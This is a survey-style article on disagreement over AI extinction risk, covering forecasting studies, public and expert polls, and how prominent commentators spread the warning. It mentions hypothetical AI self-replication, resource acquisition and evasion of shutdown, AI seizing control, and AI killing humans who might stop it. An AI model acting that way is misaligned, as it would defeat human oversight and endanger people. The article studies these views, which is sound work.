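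Some readers thought the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments, and others thought the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. FRI therefore brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

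The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could transform this century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view and look for evidence that might change their own mind. They also debated in an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

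Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined more narrowly than usual. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI took permanent control but billions of people lived on in reasonable comfort.

The sceptics' median estimate began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously, which had happened outside the project. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap that remained. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had.

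FRI picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics do not work in AI, so the group is not typical of AI researchers. A researcher who has never encountered the arguments might still be persuaded by them. But the study shows that informed, patient people can understand the case for extinction risk and still think extinction is very unlikely.

Individual estimates varied widely within each group. By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% (one in a million) to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was therefore within half a percentage point of the lowest in the concerned group, but about 20,000 times the lowest among the sceptics.

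### What each side expects AI to do

If the dispute were about how fast AI will improve, the next few years should settle much of it. Participants suggested about 250 events that might change their minds. For the most promising ones, FRI had them estimate how likely each event was to happen by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be by 2100 if it did.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
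|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

These are group medians, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions. Even so, they show that different developments would change each side's mind. An agreed solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' view, since they had never thought misalignment likely to kill everyone. If AI solved new mathematical problems, which tends to make headlines, it would hardly affect either side's level of concern.

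Evidence that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that finding out whether AI can do this would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if testers found no such evidence. FRI did not ask about several surprising events occurring together, which might narrow the gap more.

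The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Asked how likely AI was to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen.

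FRI also asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| When such a disaster happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The two groups' estimates over a thousand years are close. The concerned participants think the danger will come soon or not at all. The sceptics instead expect AI to gain power gradually. They argued that the last few human tasks would be hard to automate, that machines would gain physical skills more slowly than mental ones, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

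The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned group's median estimate for extinction through human misuse of AI by 2100 was about 17 times the sceptics' (0.5% against 0.03%). Its median for extinction that an AI brings about intentionally was 600 times the sceptics' (12% against 0.02%). Sceptics accepted that a machine could develop goals that made killing everyone useful, but thought these were a small fraction of the goals it might have. The concerned group replied that nearly any goal would make killing everyone useful, because humans use resources that the machine could use and might try to stop it.

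A later FRI project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters by itself. LEAP regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and others. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. That fivefold difference is much smaller than the final gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023, who were more than 150-fold apart on a different and more extreme outcome. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that two people could agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree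 widely about the risk.

Superforecasters were calmer than experts about larger disasters but gave higher odds of smaller ones. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Forecasters who doubted that anything would kill a tenth of humanity sometimes argued that smaller disasters like these would frighten governments into action first.

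### Who has to prove what

Both groups in the 2023 study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought the prediction that everyone will be dead by 2100 needs strong support, because humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. In their view, a theoretical argument with several steps does not provide that support. The concerned group began with what humans did to other species. Large mammals on most continents went extinct after a more intelligent animal arrived, so this group found it more surprising to claim that people will live safely alongside machines cleverer than themselves.

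The starting assumption can determine the estimate. A sceptic might say that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with an even chance, which makes its probability about 3%. A worried person might say that survival requires five things to go right, each with an even chance, which makes the probability of extinction about 97%. Nobody in the study used these exact figures, but participants on both sides described their reasoning this way. Both calculations also assume that the steps are independent, which is probably wrong because a society that misses one danger sign is more likely to miss the next.

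The sceptics tend to predict slow change, and such predictions have a respectable record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions to resolve, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Such a rule looks accurate every year until a disaster happens, so its record is weak evidence about extinction. The concerned group has no comparable record, since its main comparison is with animals that never had the chance to design their successors.

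### Whom each side trusts

For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If superforecasters collectively put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's median would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views was no reason to change one's own.

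Rosenberg and colleagues think people are swayed by colleagues whose judgement they trust probably because they expect those colleagues to change their minds only when something important has come to light, rather than out of tribal loyalty. Relying on trusted colleagues is sensible when nobody can check everything, but if the two sides trust different people, they will give the same news different weight.

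The study's concerned and sceptical participants already belonged to different social circles. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended many of the concerned participants, while most of the sceptics came from forecasting tournaments. In Field's survey, too, the clearest division was between safety researchers and everyone else, while academics and people in industry gave fairly similar answers. It is hard to know whether researchers' social circles shape their beliefs or the other way round, because no experiment can assign them friends and employers at random. People who come to fear AI also move into AI safety, where they meet others who fear it.

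### Whose forecasts came true

Superforecasters earned their name by being right about geopolitics, usually over periods of less than two years, but they have done badly on AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts had assigned 24.6%.

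Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Looking back over 18 months, Todd concluded that experts had underestimated AI and superforecasters had underestimated it even more, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd, a writer who argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, has a stake in the argument and chose which forecasts to examine, but he includes his own misses.

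People who were right about AI's abilities are not necessarily right about extinction. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts expected more change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

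Only a small share of the questions have resolved, and most were not about AI, so a link could still appear. For now, a superforecaster's general record is a weak reason to accept a low estimate of extinction risk, particularly since that record did not carry over to forecasts of AI progress, and a good record on benchmarks is a weak reason to accept a high estimate. Todd notes that most forecasters of both kinds correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. This supports the normal-technology view.

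### Which sceptical arguments still stand

Progress in mathematics has removed one reason for a low estimate of the risk, the belief that AI cannot discover anything new. A respondent to Field's survey wrote that language models lacked the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Marcus had dismissed Eric Schmidt's 2025 prediction of such progress as "pure fantasy".

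Some arguments about capability have weakened but have not been refuted. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Those views are harder to hold after two years in which AI progressed faster than nearly every forecast. But a machine that proves theorems may still be unable to run a factory or repair a power station. The sceptics in FRI's study said in 2023 that physical skills would come later than mental ones, and success in mathematics does not test that claim.

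Other arguments never relied on AI being incapable. Mitchell and LeCun doubt that a superintelligence would want to harm people. Several of FRI's sceptics pointed out that killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people, because some live in remote places. They also expected governments and companies to react once AI began to cause serious harm. All of these arguments could hold even if AI had solved every problem in mathematics. The sceptics had said in advance that AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030 would barely change their risk estimates, and they had thought it more likely to happen than the concerned group had.

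FRI's sceptics named evidence that would make them much more worried, including an AI that influenced an election on its own initiative, or two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Their argument that society will react in time also depends partly on AI capability. The sceptics of 2023 assumed that society would have centuries to adapt. In the 2026 LEAP survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

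## How far the public and the experts differ

The American public is much more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it. The gap is wide on general questions about AI's benefits, disappears on bias, and reverses on elections and a few occupations. The gap on extinction is hard to measure because pollsters have rarely asked both groups the same question, and the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In October 2025, 53% of US adults told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked British adults in the summer of 2024 to list likely causes of human extinction in their own words, an estimated 9% mentioned AI.

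### The same questions for both groups

The fullest comparison is a Pew Research Center study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It recruits the adults by randomly sampling home addresses and weights their answers to match the population. To find experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered technical research, business, policy and ethics, among other subjects. It surveyed those who lived in the United States and confirmed that they worked on AI. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who replied.

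Two chapters of the study, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) and *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, give the detailed results.

| Answer in 2024 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
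| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 50% | 61% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

A newspaper could use the first four rows to report that the public fears AI and experts do not, or the last two to report the opposite. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38%, compared with 23% of the public). One possible reason is that experts think more highly of the technology. Among them, 51% said today's AI would drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 19% of the public. Someone who believes that has more reason both to welcome AI and to worry about truck drivers' jobs.

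The two groups agreed on regulation. Nearly six in ten of each worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both also lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, so people can evidently be optimistic about AI without trusting the firms that make it.

The Pew question closest to extinction was whether AI would cause major harm to humans. A larger share of the public (35%) than of experts expected this, but the two groups differed more in how many called it unlikely (46% of experts and 18% of the public). Nearly half the public gave neither answer. "Major harm" could also mean a wave of fatal accidents, so the 35% is not an estimate of how many people expect extinction.

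The size of the gap depends partly on which experts replied. Among those who did, 63% of men expected AI's effect on the country to be positive, compared with 36% of women. The overall share was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. Had half been women with the same views, the overall share would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. The sample's gender balance therefore widens the gap but accounts for only a small part of it.

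Pew has since updated its figures for the public, but not for the experts. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 71% expected fewer jobs. The experts answered in 2024, so differences between these figures and theirs could partly reflect two years of rapid progress in AI.

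### Weighing risk against benefit

In a German study, *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why the two groups reach different verdicts. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, about two-thirds of whom were in Germany. Each person was given 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

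Experts saw less risk than the public (an average of 19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5). Their overall judgment was close to neutral, at −4, while the public's was −20.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much one rating changes with another when the rest stay the same. Among experts, a 10-point rise in perceived benefit went with a 6.2-point rise in the overall verdict, and a 10-point rise in perceived risk went with a 2.0-point fall. Among the public, the verdict rose 7.0 points with benefit and fell 3.6 points with risk. Experts therefore gave risk about a third of the weight they gave benefit, and the public gave it about half.

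The public and the experts reach different overall verdicts mainly because they see different amounts of risk and benefit in AI. The different weights they give to risk and benefit explain almost none of the gap. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula gives a verdict of about −20, the same as the public's actual verdict. The experts give risk less weight, but this is offset by a lower starting point, because an expert who sees neither risk nor benefit in AI still judges it slightly negatively. The expert ratio is also imprecise. With only 119 experts, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to about seven.

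The study asked both groups about statements close to the extinction debate. Experts rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" within ten years at −76 on average, and the public rated it at −20, one of the largest differences in the study. For AI that people can no longer control, the averages were −24 for experts and +18 for the public. But experts thought it more likely than the public did that criminals would misuse AI (91 against 68) and that AI would favour certain groups of people (67 against 13), and they rated both as riskier.

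These comparisons use the same wording for both groups, but each expert rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts will have rated any one of them. The researchers found many of the experts through their own professional networks, and only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The experts were also much younger than the public sample and mostly men. A difference as large as the one on destroying humanity is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences on single statements mean little.

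### How the format changes answers about extinction

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction in at least five ways. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race and how likely they thought this was. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked how likely it was by specific dates, and had people choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a short list. YouGov (2025) offered 11 named threats and let people choose up to three. Rethink Priorities' British survey gave no list. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted in May and June 2026.

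| What people said about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| Very or somewhat likely to end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of it | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
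| Among the three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| At least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| Among the three likeliest causes, with no list (Britain) | Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024 | 9% |
| The single likeliest cause, from a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in date, country and sample. But most of the formats were used within the same few years, and the five results from April 2023 alone run from 4% to 46%.

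The figure is lower when the question sets a deadline. YouGov set none when it asked about likelihood, so a person who thought AI might cause human extinction in the year 4000 could reasonably answer "somewhat likely". The figure is also lower when respondents have to choose between AI and other threats. In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI came fifth of nine for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Someone who worried about all five in that order would count towards the 46%, but would leave AI out when choosing three. AI's rank is a steadier guide to opinion than any of the percentages, since AI also came fifth in YouGov's 2025 list and last of the five specific threats in Rethink Priorities' shorter list.

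Asking about one threat at a time also picks up some very weak opinions. In 2023, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats. When YouGov made people choose between threats in 2025, 2% picked aliens. AI fell proportionally much less, from 46% to 16%, which suggests that many of the people who say they are concerned about it really are.

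The British survey asked an open question. Its 1,452 respondents typed in three things they thought most likely to cause extinction within 100 years. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who later named it unprompted. People usually filled all three blanks but chose only about two items from YouGov's list, so most threats should have scored higher without a list. Climate change did, but AI scored lower. Rethink Priorities suggests either that people seldom think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly. The survey results don't show which is right, though the answer matters to campaigners. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats,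 used a similar open question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

Public concern about AI looks lowest when people rank it against ordinary political issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and put AI there. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, close to the 6% among all voters. The poll shows only that the rest put at least two other issues first, not that they "don't care", as the headline put it. They may think the danger is distant, or doubt that a vote could do anything about it.

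### What "concerned about the possibility" means

YouGov asked people how concerned they were "about the possibility" that AI would end the human race. Because "concerned" can refer to likelihood, severity or anxiety, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could give the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is tiny but too serious to ignore.

YouGov's results show that people can think a cause of extinction is likely without being concerned about it. In the same poll, 62% said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably some religious people expect such an end and are not troubled by it. For AI the two figures were almost equal (44% and 46%), but that does not prove that the same people gave both answers.

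The answers were not fully consistent either. Early in the poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. When asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons, although anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end. Naming a cause seems to make the danger feel more real. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey made a similar mistake when they gave loss of control a higher probability than AI disasters of every kind, so expertise does little to prevent it.

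"Risk" is as ambiguous as "concern". The German experts rated AI that writes scientific articles on its own as riskier (42) than AI that destroys humanity (31). They can hardly have thought the articles would be worse, so they probably rated the destruction of humanity lower because they thought it would not happen. Other respondents may have rated only how bad it would be.

### Which changes of wording matter

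Changing a poll question does not always change the result. Some people complained that YouGov's first poll on extinction had primed respondents, because it asked beforehand about AI surpassing human intelligence and quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, YouGov removed the question about intelligence, moved the quotation later and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern was 46% both times. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the campaigners' argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could have missed a difference of a few points, but it rules out a large one.

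The answer options seem to affect poll results more than the arguments around them do. In an Economist/YouGov poll from early March 2026, 16% of respondents said AI's effects on society would be "entirely" or "mostly" positive (YouGov, 2026). A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) offered "very" or "somewhat" positive instead, and 31% chose one of them. The negative share hardly changed, at 47% and 46%. It is easier to call AI somewhat positive than mostly positive, so a writer could report almost twice as many optimists by citing the later poll.

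Offering a middle option has a similar effect. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In February, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 31% expected a negative effect on them personally. Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and 46% chose one of these. If about half of that group had leaned towards harm when pressed, the two polls would agree. Pew's figure was 43% in 2024, when its question had no "equally" option, so the fall to 31% doesn't show that Americans have become less worried.

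Other wording changes alter the subject itself:

- **Whose risk:** In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but 34.7% said so of the risk to the average American.
- **Conditions:** Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, that advanced AI would very likely do significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards". A person who fully expects good safeguards could agree.
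- **What AI is:** Early in 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities did not use that description a few months later and found 48%, though it also offered more gradations of good and harm.

Opinion on jobs is much less sensitive to wording than opinion on extinction. In 2026, 71% of Americans in a Pew poll, 70% in a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll and 64% in a YouGov poll said AI would reduce the number of jobs, although the three questions were worded differently. Most people have seen jobs disappear and can form a view before being polled. Many seem to work out what they think about extinction while answering, so they rely more on what is in the question.

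### Where public and expert answers on extinction can be compared

None of these polls asked large samples of both the public and AI researchers the same question about extinction. The closest comparison is between their probability estimates. In Rethink Priorities' US poll of June 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%. AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for the same outcome and date, though they had spent months on their forecasts and the poll's respondents only minutes. The AI Impacts median was 5%, a third of the public's figure, even though it also covers permanent disempowerment, which ought to make it higher.

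These comparisons all suggest that the public gives higher odds of extinction from AI than experts do. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the public's most common answer was only about 1%, and college graduates in one experiment cut their estimates nearly a million-fold after seeing the odds of some rare events. A gap of 10 percentage points could shrink to almost nothing if pollsters included the odds of a rare event, such as a lightning strike, with the question.

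The 9% of Britons who named AI can't be compared with the 3% of researchers who named existential risk in the UCL survey, because the Britons were listing causes of extinction and the researchers were listing worries about AI. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" in the UCL survey might well have written "AI" in response to Rethink Priorities' question about extinction.

When YouGov asked Americans in February and March 2026, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, as were 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. The industry includes sales staff and network engineers, and the question did not mention AI, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers think. They do suggest that working in the industry is not enough to make people less worried about technology.

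### Whether people who use AI worry more

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not more anxious about everything. Age may explain part of the difference, because young people tend to use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 64.

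Some later evidence also suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of public fear. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Those respondents rated their own knowledge, but the Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge and found that high scorers were more likely than others to consider the risks of very advanced AI a good reason not to build it.

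However, non-users are now more pessimistic than users about AI's general effects. In the Economist/YouGov poll of March 2026, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. Age does not easily explain this, because Pew found in February that older adults, who use chatbots less, were also less likely than the young to expect a negative effect on society. People who dislike AI may avoid using it.

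The 2023 and 2026 results can both be true, because a person can find a chatbot useful, expect it to benefit society and still fear what later systems might do. But the 2023 result is too old to describe today's users. According to Pew, the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% by February 2026, so the early adopters of 2023 are now a minority of users. No one will know whether frequent users are still more worried about extinction until a pollster asks them the 2023 question again.

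## Famous commentators and signed statements

Poll respondents who had never thought about extinction from AI may still remember that Stephen Hawking was worried about it. Hawking was a physicist who had never worked on AI, and most of the best-known people giving the warning in 2014 and 2015 were also from outside the field. In 2023 some of the field's leading researchers signed a similar warning, along with the heads of several of the largest AI companies. By 2026 a king and a prince were repeating what those companies' staff had said. The speakers have changed much more than the argument, so one can ask how much the warning's reach has depended on who was giving it.

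### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In October 2014 Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) includes the remark in its history of the idea. Musk also compared AI's developers to the man in a horror story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. A few weeks later, while answering questions on Reddit, Bill Gates said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

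Gates's claim was milder than the other two. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if managed well, and he expected their intelligence to become a concern a few decades later. This difference was easy to miss when writers listed the three men together. Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct warn Oxford University researchers* (2015), a security company's blog post, quoted the two entrepreneurs first and then, for readers still unpersuaded, turned to "the man they call The Greatest Living Physicist". Making a fortune in software or developing a theory of black holes gives a person little insight into how an advanced AI would behave.

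The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has studied this kind of borrowed authority. Earlier research on expertise mostly looked at the relationship between specialists and lay people. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) adds the "expanding expert", a scientist who uses prestige earned in one field to become a spokesperson in another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) argues that such prestigious commentators shaped the public view of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, although their knowledge of AI was questionable.

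The evidence is a chronology. Galanos put the commentators' statements in the press in order and traced them into government documents in the EU, the UK and the US. The main events, with some that the later thesis adds, run as follows:

- **2014:** Hawking wrote an article for *The Independent* with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a best-seller, and Musk gave his first warnings.
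- **2016:** Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Proposals to regulate AI and robotics often cited him that year, while AI practitioners were largely absent from the documents.
- **2017:** Musk called for regulation, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that it made no sense to regulate against a threat nobody could foresee.
- **2018:** Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, wrote in *The Atlantic* that society was unprepared for AI. Scotland's first minister shared the article, and AI researchers mocked it. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, asked whether Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts on the Vietnam War.

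*The Independent*'s headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the one author who had written a standard AI textbook. Hawking got the credit for the warning because he was famous. Russell's role complicates Galanos's account, because it means a leading specialist helped write one of the first and most influential of the outsiders' warnings.

A chronology can show that officials cited Hawking, but not what they would have written if he had said nothing. Officials also did not always follow famous commentators. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligence in 2018 and concluded that AI's real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". In The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentator objected that the committee might be missing the existential risk, naming Hawking, Musk and Gates in support.

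In his reply to Kissinger, which Galanos quotes, LeCun gave a reason why most of the commentary came from outsiders. He said that serious scientists avoid speculative predictions to protect their credibility. He added, more or less as a joke, that people used to power worry about robots taking over because taking over is their own job. The point about credibility is plausible, since a physicist who is wrong about AI loses little standing among physicists, whereas an AI researcher has to face colleagues who know the subject. If many specialists stayed silent for this reason, their absence from the newspapers is weak evidence of what they believed.

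### How the warning spread on Twitter

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman studied the same period in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, using tweets from 2007 to 2018. They wanted to know when significant numbers of people on Twitter began to connect AI with danger, what kind of danger they had in mind, and what had prompted the connection. They looked for the sequence of steps described by the social amplification framework.

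The sequence normally starts with an event, such as a leak at a chemical plant. There was no such event with AI, and Neri and Cozman found that experts taking public positions provided the first signal. Journalists, institutions and ordinary users then pass a signal on, and each can strengthen or weaken it by repeating some parts and dropping others. After Musk and Hawking spoke in late 2014, worry about existential risk spread on Twitter. Other worries, such as the effects of sex robots, concerned smaller groups.

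The last step is the secondary effects, or what people do because they now see a risk. After a leak, these might be lawsuits, lost sales and stricter rules. Neri and Cozman point out that the effects can also be neutral or good, and in AI's case they include new companies, new research institutes and a White House policy initiative. Some of those institutes then produced further warnings. Musk, who had drawn attention to the risk, also helped pay for research on it by giving money to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he joined the advisory board of a similar centre in Cambridge. A critic would call this a self-sustaining loop, while a supporter would say that a worried rich person ought to fund research.

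Tweets are a good record of when a subject became popular, but they have several weaknesses as evidence about the public:

- Someone who tweets Hawking's remark may agree with it, laugh at it or have read only the headline.
- People who never post leave no trace, and they were most of the population.
- A widely shared story can produce thousands of tweets in a week without changing how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

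Timing is also weak evidence of cause. *Superintelligence* had appeared in the summer of 2014, Hollywood had released a film about a scientist's mind uploaded to a computer, and AI was improving quickly. Neri and Cozman say that tracing the message's spread would require reconstructing the network of who passed it to whom, and they leave that to later research.

They call the people behind the signal "experts", a description Galanos disputes. The two studies mostly agree on what happened: prominent people spoke, and attention followed. Whether the attention was deserved depends partly on what AI specialists thought at the time.

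### What AI researchers thought in 2014 and 2015

Two mathematicians close to the research of their day gave similar warnings long before Hawking's interview. Galanos notes that Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, worried in 1950 about where such machines might lead. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

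Luke Muehlhauser responded to the coverage of Musk and Hawking in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied the risk. He cited a survey that asked the most-cited living AI scientists about the effects of human-level AI. On average, they gave a 40% chance to "on balance good" and 8% to "existential catastrophe". Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey, had written to 100 scientists and received only 29 replies. The 8% is still close to the 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023 with a similar question and a sample nearly a hundred times as large.

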